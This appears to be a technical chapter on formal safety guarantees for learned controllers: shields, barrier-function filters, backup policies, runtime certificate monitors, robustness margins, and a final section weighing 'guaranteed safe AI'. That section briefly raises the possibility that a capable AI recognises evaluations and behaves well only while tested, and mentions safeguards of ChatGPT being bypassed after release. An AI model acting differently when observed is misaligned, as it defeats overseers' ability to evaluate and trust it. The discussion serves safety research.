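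Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it may close again, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres. Between these limits, the learner can look for the schedule that uses the least energy. The game has only 602 states because the model omits the heater's energy use, which does not affect overflow.

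A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose and then replace any unsafe choice. Either way, it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation. If the real inflow reached 3 litres per second, the guarantee would no longer apply, because the game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller.

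### The nearest allowed action

When states and actions are continuous, a filter usually uses a control barrier function, which is at least zero on a set where a safe action always exists. At each step, the filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice among those that satisfy the barrier condition.

Take the car that approaches a wall, with distance d, speed v and brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s². The function h = d − v²/6 is a valid control barrier function. If u is the acceleration, h changes at the rate −v − uv/3. Suppose the filter requires this rate to be at least −h. For a moving car, that means

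u ≤ −3 + 3h/v

At 20 m/s and 80 m from the wall, h is 13.3, so u can be at most −1 m/s². If the policy outputs +1, the filter replaces it with −1, the nearest allowed value. At 150 m the limit is +9.5, so the filter leaves the +1 unchanged. At the edge of the set, where h is zero, the limit is −3. The brakes can always achieve that, so the filter always has an allowed value to output.

An action often has several components, such as a robot's velocity along two axes. Write the barrier condition as a·u ≥ b, where the vector a and the number b depend on the state. If the policy's action u violates it, the nearest action that satisfies it is

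u + (b − a·u) a / |a|²

as long as no other limit applies. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use this formula because it is much faster than a numerical solver when thousands of simulations run in parallel. They also prove that a controller that acts only at fixed intervals may let h dip slightly below zero, by an amount that vanishes as the intervals shrink.

Finding h is the hard part. Setting h = d, the obvious choice for the car, does not work because its rate of change is −v whatever the brakes do at that moment, so the filter cannot change that rate by adjusting the braking.

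### Backup policies

With a backup policy, the designer doesn't need to find a formula for h and only has to prove that a small region, the base set, is invariant under some simple controller. A state is acceptable if the backup policy brings the system from that state to the base set within a fixed time without leaving the safe set. A simulation can test this while the machine runs.

For the car, the base set can be standing still in front of the wall, and the backup can be braking at 2 m/s². Braking from 20 m/s takes 100 m. Suppose the policy proposes holding that speed for another 0.1 seconds, which moves the car 2 m closer to the wall. If the car is 103 m away, it would end up at 101 m, where the backup still works, so the filter allows the action. If it is 101 m away, it would end up at 99 m, so the filter blocks the action and the backup takes over. Every allowed action leads to a state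 from which the backup works, so a safe continuation is always available.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters of this kind. Model predictive shielding applies the test just described, one step at a time. Gatekeeper looks further ahead for the longest time the policy can run before the backup has to take over. It therefore accepts every action that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes more. A backup control barrier function uses the worst margin along the simulated backup path as h and, instead of switching between controllers, picks the action nearest to the policy's that satisfies the barrier condition.

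All three are only as permissive as their backup. Hand-designed backups tend to be cautious or clumsy, so learning one makes sense.

### PS2-RL

PS2-RL, a method from Yun and colleagues, learns the backup first and the task afterwards. Near a state that the machine can hold, such as a steady hover, a standard linear controller provably keeps the machine in a small base set; the proof uses a Lyapunov function. In the first phase, reinforcement learning trains a network to steer the machine into the base set from outside. A run that arrives safely after N steps scores βᴺ, with β just below 1, and a run that fails scores 0. With β = 0.98, arrival after 10 steps scores 0.82 and arrival after 50 steps scores 0.36, so training favours quick arrival.

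The method does not require verifying this network. If the network performs badly from some state, the simulated backup path from there fails, and the method does not certify that state. Poor training therefore makes the filter more restrictive but not unsafe.

The second phase freezes the backup and trains a separate network for the task. A projection layer replaces the network's output with the nearest action that satisfies the backup barrier conditions. A candidate action changes the next state and therefore the whole backup path that would follow. The layer computes how far each point on the path would move and requires that no safety margin shrink too fast. These requirements and the actuator limits give 110 linear inequalities for the quadrotor's four controls. The layer is differentiable, so training can account for the correction when it adjusts the network's weights.

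The safety theorem holds for any task network, trained or not. It assumes that

- the designer knows the equations of motion exactly, they involve no chance, and the action enters them linearly,
- the base set is invariant under its linear controller,
- every starting state is one from which the frozen backup reaches the base set safely in time, and
- the barrier conditions hold along the whole backup path.

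The software checks the quadrotor's backup path at 101 points, so the last assumption also relies on the path being smooth between them. The path may not be smooth at the edge of the base set, where the backup switches from a network to a linear controller. Safety between control updates requires the controller to act often enough.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on the same vehicle and quadrotor tasks as the penalties and constrained methods, with the same number of runs. They compared it with two other filters and with a version that used an analytic controller as its backup.

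| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: lateral error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, analytic backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |

The learned backup cut the vehicle's lateral error from 0.97 m to 0.53 m, not far above the roughly 0.35 m a perfect driver would achieve within the lane. Speed error rose from 0.43 to 0.80 m/s, a trade-off favored by the reward function, which weights lateral error about 19 times as heavily. The improvement comes from a larger set of recoverable states. In the region used for training, the vehicle's learned backup succeeded from 33% of states and the analytic one from 23%. The quadrotor's learned backup recovered from 69% of the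 tested states near the ceiling, compared with 36% for the analytic one. The vehicle backup that covered 98% of the viability kernel had three seconds to reach the base set, while the one in the table had one second.

CBF-RL was safe but tracked poorly because its barrier functions were too restrictive. On the quadrotor, its condition could correct only the thrust, although this manoeuvre also requires tilting the craft. Model predictive shielding also comes with a safety argument, but its implementation still produced safety violations, which Yun and colleagues attribute to rapid switching between controllers at the edge of the lane.

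### Where the safety resides

Yun and colleagues then removed the projection layer from the best-tracking of the ten quadrotor networks. Safety fell from 100% to 0%, with the quadrotor crossing the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes. The worst breach averaged 0.49 m, close to the half metre by which the reference loop exceeds the ceiling. The network had apparently learned to follow the whole loop, with only the layer keeping the quadrotor below the ceiling. Nothing in training discouraged this, because the reward depended only on the corrected flight.

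In the opposite test, they trained a network without the layer and added it only afterwards. Every episode was safe, as the theorem predicts, but the quadrotor followed the loop less closely. Training through the layer gave errors in position, velocity and attitude that were 41% to 45% lower, with a position error of about 0.50 m instead of 0.91 m. These figures come from one network on one task, so the percentages could well differ elsewhere.

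The safety guarantee therefore depends on the layer, the backup and the model of the dynamics, while the task network provides performance. Engineers can retrain the task network as often as they like without a new proof. But anyone who copies the trained network to another machine without its layer gets a controller with no guarantee, which may also be worse than one produced by ordinary training.

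Yang and colleagues found this on a simpler task, in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts. A network trained behind a filter succeeded in 98.8% of layouts with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. A network that never had a filter or a safety reward succeeded in 51.4%. When they also penalised the filter-trained network for needing correction, it succeeded in 99.0% of layouts with the filter on and 92.7% with it off. With the penalty alone and no filter at any stage, the network succeeded in 91.9%, so the penalty accounts for most of what the network learned about avoiding obstacles.

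They went on to run a humanoid robot without a filter, partly because noisy sensors make filters hard to use on one. That may be a reasonable engineering choice, but it gives up the guarantee. Alshiekh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about shields that override actions. Even if training penalizes each unsafe choice, the final policy may still make some, so the shield has to stay on after training.

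When a policy trains with the filter in place, its value estimates should use the action that the filter executed, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Otherwise, they would credit outcomes to actions that were never taken. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an ideal filter, which blocks every unsafe action and nothing else, does not reduce long-run performance. Real filters also block some safe actions, and the gap between the two backups in the table shows how much that can matter.

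### Safe but stuck

A filter guarantees only the avoidance half of a reach-avoid specification. Its condition does not depend on the target, and its corrections can prevent a system from reaching a target it would otherwise have reached.

Suppose a robot moves in a two-dimensional plane and its policy sets its velocity to u = −q at position q, so it heads straight for the origin at a speed equal to its distance from it. A long, flat wall blocks the way, with its near face at x = 4. When the robot touches the wall at (4, 2), the policy outputs (−4, −2). The barrier function there is h = x − 4, so a = (1, 0) and b = 0, and the formula for the nearest action gives (0, −2). The robot slides along the wall towards (4, 0). At that point the policy outputs (−4, 0), the filter changes it to (0, 0), and the robot stays there. Every trajectory that meets the wall ends at (4, 0), although without the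 wall the policy would reach the origin from any starting point.

A round pillar is less likely to trap a robot. A robot slightly to one side of the sticking point slides away from it and around the pillar, so a robot gets stuck only if it approaches along the exact line that leads to that point.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) found in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that such traps can arise even in linear systems with a single convex obstacle. Their controllers combined a barrier condition with a Lyapunov condition, and they proposed an extension that avoids resting points on the obstacle's boundary. For filters that only correct a given policy, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that new resting points always lie on the boundary of the safe set. Choosing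 a different valid barrier function for the same set does not move or remove them. In one of their examples, a stable trap exists under every policy that would otherwise converge to the target. Filters can also cause endless cycles or send trajectories off to infinity, although suitable tuning can prevent this in some classes of systems. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives such design conditions for linear systems.

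Backup-based filters can be so cautious that they prevent a system from completing its task. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway, where an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's speed. The backup was to hide in a pocket at the side. Model predictive shielding and the backup control barrier function kept sending the robot back to the pocket, so it stayed safe but never reached its goal. Gatekeeper let the robot hide once, determined that it could still retreat later, and got it to the goal.

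Proving arrival would require a reach-avoid certificate for the closed loop in which the policy and filter act together as a single policy. PS2-RL offers no such proof, but its training discourages standstills because a vehicle that stops following its path earns less reward. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) covers the harder case of several overlapping obstacles and gives conditions under which a filter always has an allowed action and under which deadlocks exist.

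### Models and computing time

Every filter predicts what an action will do, so it needs a model. That model can be a simulator, and Zhao and colleagues build their safeguard by querying one whose inner workings they treat as unknown. This makes filters usable where nobody has written down the dynamics, but the proof then applies to the simulator rather than the real system.

The filter also has to finish before the next action is due. PS2-RL needed 0.34 milliseconds per decision for the vehicle and 0.62 for the quadrotor on a data-centre graphics card, which a small drone would not carry. Adding two walls raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 and the time to 0.82 milliseconds. In the hallway, where the filter acted every 100 milliseconds, Kim and colleagues measured average computation times between 1.3 and 10.9 milliseconds. The computation for a backup path grows roughly with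 the cube of the number of state variables, far more slowly than the exponential growth of a grid, so PS2-RL can handle ten variables. The second phase of the quadrotor's training took about 13 hours.

### Checking a certificate during operation

A neural certificate that is too large to verify in advance can still be checked in part while the system runs. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, propose a monitor that checks the certificate only where the system might go next. At each step, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a given time. It uses only the limits on the actions, so it does not need to know the policy. It then checks the certificate's conditions in that region. If they fail anywhere, it raises a warning and a fail-safe takes over.

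This can save a great deal of computation, because the number of grid points along a single path does not grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The saving is smaller in practice because the region ahead is wider than a path.

The check must also look far enough ahead. Suppose the monitor reads the state every 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe needs 2 seconds to work. One check can take up to 0.1 seconds, and the next result may come 0.1 seconds later, so each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound if it looks this far ahead and every check finishes within one interval.

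The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite rendezvous with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. Full verification of a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons had produced no result after two hours. The monitor found violations of the certificate's conditions during operation, and its checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead. Another certificate, with 16 layers, was known to be false. The monitor flagged it in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. A false certificate can therefore hold everywhere near the states that a particular run visits. A warning also does not mean that the satellite is about to leave the safe set, so a long lookahead may trigger the fail-safe unnecessarily.

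The soundness theorem assumes that every check finishes on time, but the reported times are averages. Checks take longest near the boundary of the certified set, where the monitor must examine the most pieces of the network and the fail-safe has the least time to act. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may come too late if the system is already close to leaving the set.

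## What the guarantee assumes about the real system

A certificate proves something about the equations and sets that engineers wrote down. For the machine itself, it establishes only a conditional claim:

The closed loop has the certified property if the dynamics model, noise distribution, state measurements and chosen sets are all correct.

Even a flawless check of the certificate does not test whether the real system meets the guarantee's assumptions. Most certificates have some slack, though, so small errors in those assumptions do not always invalidate the conclusion.

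### How much error a certificate tolerates

Take the one-number system without noise, with V = |x| and the target |x| ≤ 0.1. Outside the target, V falls by at least 0.02 per step. Suppose that the real system also receives a push d that the model leaves out:

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + d(t)

V has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the push can raise its next value by at most |d|. If no push exceeds 0.019, V still falls by at least 0.001 per step, and the proof guarantees arrival within 900 steps instead of 45. The true worst case rises from 11 steps to 24. With a constant push of 0.03, the state approaches 0.15 and never reaches the target. Even a constant push of exactly 0.02 prevents arrival, because the state approaches 0.1 from above without reaching it.

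The avoidance guarantee holds under much larger errors. The barrier function B = |x| − 2 still works for pushes of up to 0.4, because a state with |x| at most 2 then moves to one with |x| at most 1.6 + 0.4 = 2. A designer who doubts the model's accuracy can therefore certify avoidance separately and keep that guarantee even when the arrival guarantee fails.

In general, suppose that the true next state is always within δ of the predicted one, and that V has Lipschitz constant L. Then

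V(true next) ≤ V(predicted next) + Lδ ≤ V(now) − ε + Lδ

so V remains a certificate, with a smaller decrease, as long as L × δ is below ε. Multiplying V by ten does not help, since it raises L and ε alike.

This rule is conservative. If a weak motor delivers only half of each commanded action, the closed loop becomes 0.9x. At x = 1 the model is wrong by 0.1, five times the margin, but V still falls at every step and the system reaches its target. When the error exceeds the margin, this argument no longer applies, and the system may or may not fail.

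Measurement errors affect the system through the policy. If the sensor reports the state x as x + e, the policy chooses −0.2(x + e) and the next state is 0.8x − 0.2e. The error acts like a push one fifth its size, so the certificate still holds for sensor errors below 0.1. If the policy's output changed 20 times as fast as its input, the certificate would hold only for errors below 0.001.

For random systems, the certified probability depends on the noise distribution. With pushes of +0.3 or −0.3, the steepest certificate for the noisy example guaranteed that the failure rate was at most 0.1%. If the real system instead receives the rare pushes of 3 from the earlier comparison, the failure rate from x = 1 is about 1.5%.

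The proof also assumes that each push is independent of the earlier ones. Suppose the pushes come from a steady wind whose direction is set once, with equal odds, and never changes. Each push, taken alone, is still +0.3 or −0.3 with equal odds. But from x = 1 the system reaches its target in one step if the wind blows one way, and never if it blows the other way. It therefore succeeds half the time, although V = x² certified a success probability of at least 88.9%.

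The sets can be wrong even when the equations are exact. For example, if the designer leaves an obstacle out of the unsafe set, the proof does not cover it.

### Training for a larger margin

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, build the margin into the definition. At every non-target state where V ≤ β, their robust certificate must satisfy

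V(x) − V(y) ≥ ε for every y within δ of f(x, π(x))

The usual proof then holds, because V falls whichever of these states comes next. The push can change from step to step, and δ limits its effect on each state variable.

They compare three ways of training such a certificate. The first searches for the push that raises V the most and trains on the result. The second requires an extra decrease of L × δ at each sampled state. The third penalises the certificate network whenever an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant exceeds a limit, and searches for the lowest limit at which training still succeeds.

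The tests used an inverted pendulum and the docking task of Mandal and colleagues. For each trained network, a verifier searched for the largest δ at which the robust conditions hold everywhere. The controllers then ran from 10,000 random starting states against pushes chosen to raise V as much as possible.

| Training | Pendulum: certified δ | Pendulum: success at pushes of 0.01 | Docking: certified δ | Docking: success at pushes of 0.03 |
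|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 41% |
| Worst-case pushes | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 51% |
| Extra decrease | 0.0033 | 69% | 0.0156 | 100% |
| Lipschitz limit | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 100% |

The largest gain in certified bounds is on the pendulum, where the new bound is 5.6 times the old one. The paper reports this gain as 4.6 times, which is the size of the increase. The largest gain in success rate is a factor of 2.4, on docking. The success rates were measured with pushes larger than any certified δ, so they are test results, not guarantees. With random pushes of up to 0.05, all four controllers succeeded in every run, so random testing alone would not have shown any difference between them.

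If the docking task uses metres and seconds, as the original does, the best certificate tolerates an unexplained velocity change of up to 1.7 cm/s at each step, about what a fifth of the deputy's full thrust adds in one second.

The rule L × δ < ε would not be enough to prove these bounds, because V jumps at the edge of the target set. Wang and colleagues, like Mandal and colleagues, fix V at −10 inside the set, so a tiny push that leaves the deputy just outside can raise V a great deal. The bounds hold because the verifier checked the robust condition directly. All the tests were simulations, and the team leaves errors in observations and in the controller's output to future work.

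### When part of the system changes

Some changes affect only a known region, such as a spill on part of a warehouse floor. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, work out how much of a reach-avoid supermartingale's guarantee survives if the dynamics in that region become completely unknown. Let m be the lowest value of V there. If m is at least 1, the guaranteed probability becomes

min(p, 1 − 1/m)

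If m is below 1, the old certificate gives no guarantee at all.

The formula follows from the maximal inequality. To enter the region, a trajectory has to reach a state where V is at least m, which happens with probability at most 1/m. The bound counts every such trajectory as a failure, so it holds whatever the system does afterwards. Without knowledge of the new dynamics, the same certificate cannot guarantee a higher probability of success, because the system might stop in the region, and V would not fall.

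In the noisy example, V = x² certified a probability of at least 8/9. If the dynamics change wherever |x| is at least 2, then m is 4 and the guarantee drops to 3/4. The true probability is still 1, since the system never gets that far from zero. If the dynamics change wherever |x| is at least 0.9, then m is 0.81 and there is no guarantee.

Lutz and colleagues apply the method to a robot that crosses a warehouse of nine rooms, with a separate policy and certificate for each move between neighbouring rooms. After a change in room 2, the guarantee for moving from room 4 to room 5 falls from 88% to 70%, although that move does not go through room 2. The guarantee for the robot's planned route, which does go through room 2, drops to zero. A search over the updated certificates then finds a detour with a guarantee of at least 33%.

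Across changes in seven different rooms, VeRecycle's guarantee for the whole journey averaged 38%, compared with 20% for new certificates trained and checked from scratch and 42% for those that used the old certificates as a starting point. A new certificate for a single move took about 15 minutes on average, and VeRecycle reduced the computation about a thousandfold.

The method assumes that someone has noticed the change and knows where it ends. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that a deployed vehicle must keep checking whether the conditions of its validation still hold, for example when visibility worsens or sensor confidence drops. For a deterministic certificate, one possible check is to compare each measured state with the model's prediction. A gap of ε/L or more means the margin no longer covers the error.

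### When the dynamics are a learned network

If nobody has equations for a machine, engineers can train a network to predict its next state from recorded data. A checker can then handle the dynamics the same way it handles the policy. Wu and colleagues did this in the K-step proofs mentioned earlier. They chained K copies of the policy and the dynamics network and computed bounds on every state the chain can reach.

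The bounds loosen with each copy, so the team trained in stages, first for safety at one step, then at two, and so on, and kept training on states that had come close to a violation. Where they could not verify one policy from every starting state, they fine-tuned others and chose among them by starting state. The proofs cover 80 steps for lane following, 50 for a vehicle among moving obstacles and for a quadrotor in a vertical plane, and 15 for a quadrotor in three dimensions. Controllers from five other methods could be verified for at most 14 steps on any task. Wu and colleagues also sampled ten million starting states and found no violation within 500 steps, but the evidence beyond step K comes only from this testing.

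All these proofs concern the learned network. Suppose that its prediction is off by at most δ per step, and that the closed loop can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most c. After K steps, the real state can differ from the predicted one by up to

δ × (1 + c + c² + … + cᴷ⁻¹)

With c = 1.1, this is about 32δ after 15 steps and 1,160δ after 50. With c = 0.8, it never exceeds 5δ. A reach-avoid certificate avoids this build-up because each step only has to satisfy L × δ < ε.

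Either way, someone has to know δ, and a low average error on test data does not bound the largest error over a whole region. The data may also come from conditions that no longer apply. Zou's example is a model that has learned that poor visibility is correlated with more collisions. An engineer needs to know how safety would change if visibility itself got worse, which can't be determined from a correlation alone.

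### Guarantees from samples

Data-driven certificates do without a model. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train a neural certificate on N independent trajectories of fixed length. Their theorem has the form:

> With confidence 1 − β, a new trajectory from the same distribution breaks the certificate's conditions with probability at most r.

The confidence level allows for an unlucky set of training trajectories, while the bound r applies to the next run. r depends on how many trajectories affected the certificate. If training on only ten of them would have produced the same network, the rest in effect served as test data. For 1,000 trajectories, ten of which affected the certificate, the formula gives an r of about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

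Plain testing does better here, since 1,000 test runs without a failure bound the failure rate at about 0.3%. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge that checking the property directly is a valid alternative, but they want a certificate because it could later help to design a controller. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) extends the approach to continuous time by bounding what can go wrong between samples.

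Such a guarantee is an average over starting states, as in testing, so it would usually miss the flawed policy that fails from one start in 35,000. It also needs independent samples, which are easy to overcount. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026), 288 runs without a collision give an upper bound of 1.04% on the chance of a collision per run, at 95% confidence. But the runs used only 24 maps, with 12 starts on each, and the paper notes that the figure treats the runs as independent. If each map counts as one trial, the bound on the chance of at least one collision in 12 starts on a new map is about 12%.

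Certainty is even harder to establish from samples. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) consider a fixed policy in a system with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities. They prove that no algorithm can learn or check a ranking supermartingale using a number of samples that depends only on the system's size and the required confidence.

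The counterexample has three states. The system enters the middle state and, at each step, has a tiny probability of moving from there to the target. It reaches the target eventually, but until a sample contains that move, it looks the same as a system that stays in the middle state forever. Seeing the move with 95% confidence takes about three million samples if its probability is one in a million, and about three billion if it is one in a billion. Samples can also miss a rare move into a trap, which makes a false certificate look valid.

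Learning becomes possible if the engineer knows a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. The algorithm can then estimate the probabilities and use the expected number of steps to the target as V, which falls by exactly 1 per step on average in the estimated system. V also falls on average in the real system if the estimates are close enough. If the errors in the probabilities out of any state add up to at most η, it is enough that η times the largest value of V is below 1. When the slowest state needs 100 steps on average, this condition requires η to be below 1%. Akshay and colleagues found in experiments that certificates often remained valid even when their own condition for validity in the real system did not hold. For a physical machine, the lower bound has to come from knowledge outside the data.

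### Control from camera images

A policy that steers by camera receives an image rather than the state itself, and the image also depends on lighting, weather and whatever else is in view. Analysing the closed loop therefore requires a function from states to images, but *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of images a system might receive.

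*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz and Corso, 2021) replaces the camera with a second network trained to produce plausible images from the state. Joining this network to the controller gives a single network with few inputs, which existing tools can check. The paper proves that a controller for a taxiing aircraft keeps it on the runway and guides it towards the centre. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to the controller's response if a real camera delivers an image outside that range, such as one with an unfamiliar shadow.

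Later methods trade off how much image variation they cover against how tight their bounds are. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) generates the image from the physical state alone. A wide cell of states still produces a wide range of images and loose bounds on the action, so the method splits cells according to their effect on the action. Because it generates only one image per state, it can't represent changes in lighting. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps extra random inputs to the generator and bounds the images over all allowed values of those inputs. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) explicitly describes how geometric changes alter the image instead of using a learned generator.

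Another approach treats perception as a sensor with errors. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines statistical bounds on those errors with a symbolic analysis of the rest of the loop. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to find a bound such that the error on a new example from the same distribution will stay within it with a chosen probability.

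Letting the error bound vary with the state can allow much larger errors in some states. In the one-number system, V still falls despite a sensor error e as long as |e| is less than |x|. The system can tolerate errors of almost 1 at x = 1, but only 0.1 at the edge of the target. A single bound for all states would have to meet the stricter limit everywhere. The guarantee is still weaker if the bound holds only with some probability. If that probability is 99% at each step, the chance of at least one breach in 20 steps can be as high as 20%.

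### Tests on physical machines

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, used verified linear and neural controllers to fly a quadrotor and balance a pole on a cart. The linear controller was proved correct with a Lyapunov function, but for a linear model that leaves out disturbances and non-linear effects. The neural policies were trained by evolution strategies, which change the network's weights at random and favour the changes that score well. In simulation, these policies had passed a statistical check that requires about 460 runs without a failure to establish, with 99% confidence, that a policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios.

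The statistically verified regions were larger by volume than the certified ones, 6.14 times for the cart and 224 times for the quadrotor. Because the cart has four state variables and the quadrotor twelve, both ratios correspond to axes about 57% longer on average. Four versions of a standard reinforcement learning method failed the same check even in the smaller regions, with violations in 3% to 14% of scenarios for the cart and 5% to 48% for the quadrotor. One of them added a learned correction to the certified linear controller. The old certificate did not cover the resulting new policy, which broke the quadrotor's limits in 15% of scenarios. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) also tests combinations of this kind on the same two types of machine.

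On the real cart, all three verified controllers kept the pole up, even with a powerful fan blowing on it. The neural policy trained with noise usually settled fastest, in 58 to 86 steps. On the real quadrotor, the linear controller failed once the fan was on, while both neural policies finished the course. The linear controller's failure does not contradict its proof, because its model did not include the fan or the real aerodynamics. One neural policy had trained without noise, and the other with small random errors in its observations and actions. The statistical guarantee did not cover the fan either, so their success is evidence of robustness beyond what anyone had verified. The flights took place in an indoor cage where a motion-capture system supplied the state, so they hardly tested the assumption about measurements.

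Other policies from the same study passed the statistical check and then failed. Curcio and colleagues had saved the networks from the first stage of training, which were verified to the same 1% on the smaller region. The network trained without noise could not stabilise the cart. Neither quadrotor network completed its course in a more detailed simulator, and the one trained with noise crashed. The team concludes that the size of the verified region predicts whether a policy will transfer to hardware. That is plausible, but the later networks had also trained for longer, and the comparison covers only two machines.

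## The case for and against guaranteed safe AI

A certificate for a neural controller depends on a model, a choice of sets and a sound check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose safety arguments of the same form for AI systems in general, including systems more capable than people. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

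- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings,
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

For a neural controller, these components are the dynamics, the sets and the certificate check. Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each one on a scale starting at 0. They do not rate the docking controller from earlier, but by their descriptions it would rank roughly as follows.

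| Component | In the docking study | Approximate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Clohessy–Wiltshire equations | 3 | 5 |
| Safety specification | Initial, unsafe and target sets | 3 | 7 |
| Verifier | Check of the certificate's conditions | 9 | 10 |

A world model at level 4 would need a proof that its equations safely approximate the underlying physics. A specification at level 7 would cover everything people might want in every context. If engineers replaced the docking equations with a trained network, the world model would drop to level 1, while the verifier would stay at level 9.

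Without a world model, a verifier can only prove facts about the policy's inputs and outputs, such as that the thrust never exceeds 1 newton. It can't prove that the deputy spacecraft stays within its speed limit, because that also depends on how the spacecraft moves in response to the thrust.

The verifier may check an AI system's outputs, such as plans or programs, instead of the system itself. This resembles a safety filter, where a small proved component guards an untrusted policy. Checking outputs also answers one objection from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used software-testing tool. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. That rules out proofs about the weights but not checks on each output. The hard part is then predicting what the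 output will do in the world.

The case for guaranteed safe AI rests on four claims: testing cannot give enough assurance for very capable systems, a model can be made to err only on the cautious side, people can write down which outcomes are acceptable, and checking safety this way is feasible.

### Whether testing is enough

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing finds real failures, but point out that it can also miss them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. More tests of the same kind would then add no evidence of safety, whereas each failure-free run of a docking network lowers the upper bound on its failure rate.

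Test results also stop applying when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing intervention, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about three. Even that bound no longer holds if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars, a possibility raised in the paper.

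Proponents of guaranteed safe AI cite bridges as a precedent for relying on theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better understanding of civil engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also compares the proposal to structural engineering, but notes that engineers' models produce estimates, not guarantees. The drop in collapses therefore supports relying on better theory, but it does not show that bridges needed formal proofs.

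Neither critic claims that testing alone is enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem. The claim that testing is not enough is the best supported of the four, but it only shows stronger evidence is needed. General-purpose agents need that evidence most and are also the hardest to model.

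### Models that err on the cautious side

No model matches the world exactly, so supporters of the proposal want a sound over-approximation, a model that allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. A proof that covers every behaviour the model allows then also covers the real behaviour. To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, so that the verifier has to cover them all.

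The model has to cover every push that can really occur, but too much caution can make a proof impossible. The barrier function used earlier for the one-number system covers pushes of up to 0.4. If an engineer allowed for pushes of up to 0.7 instead, no certificate would exist for this policy, because a constant push of 0.7 drives the state towards 3.5, past the edge of the unsafe set at 3. This would be true even if the real pushes never exceeded 0.1.

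Dickson doubts that such models are achievable for the most important threats. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered only the code. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even a perfect proof of the code would leave about 80% of the risk. Biology is even harder to model. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell. Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effect on a person would require simulating about 36 trillion cells for years.

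Supporters reply that safety does not require precise predictions. For example, one could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against those on the surface of human cells and finding that none can get the virus inside. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a cautious test. But it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Supporters would also have to prove that the method for predicting how proteins interact never misses a dangerous pair.

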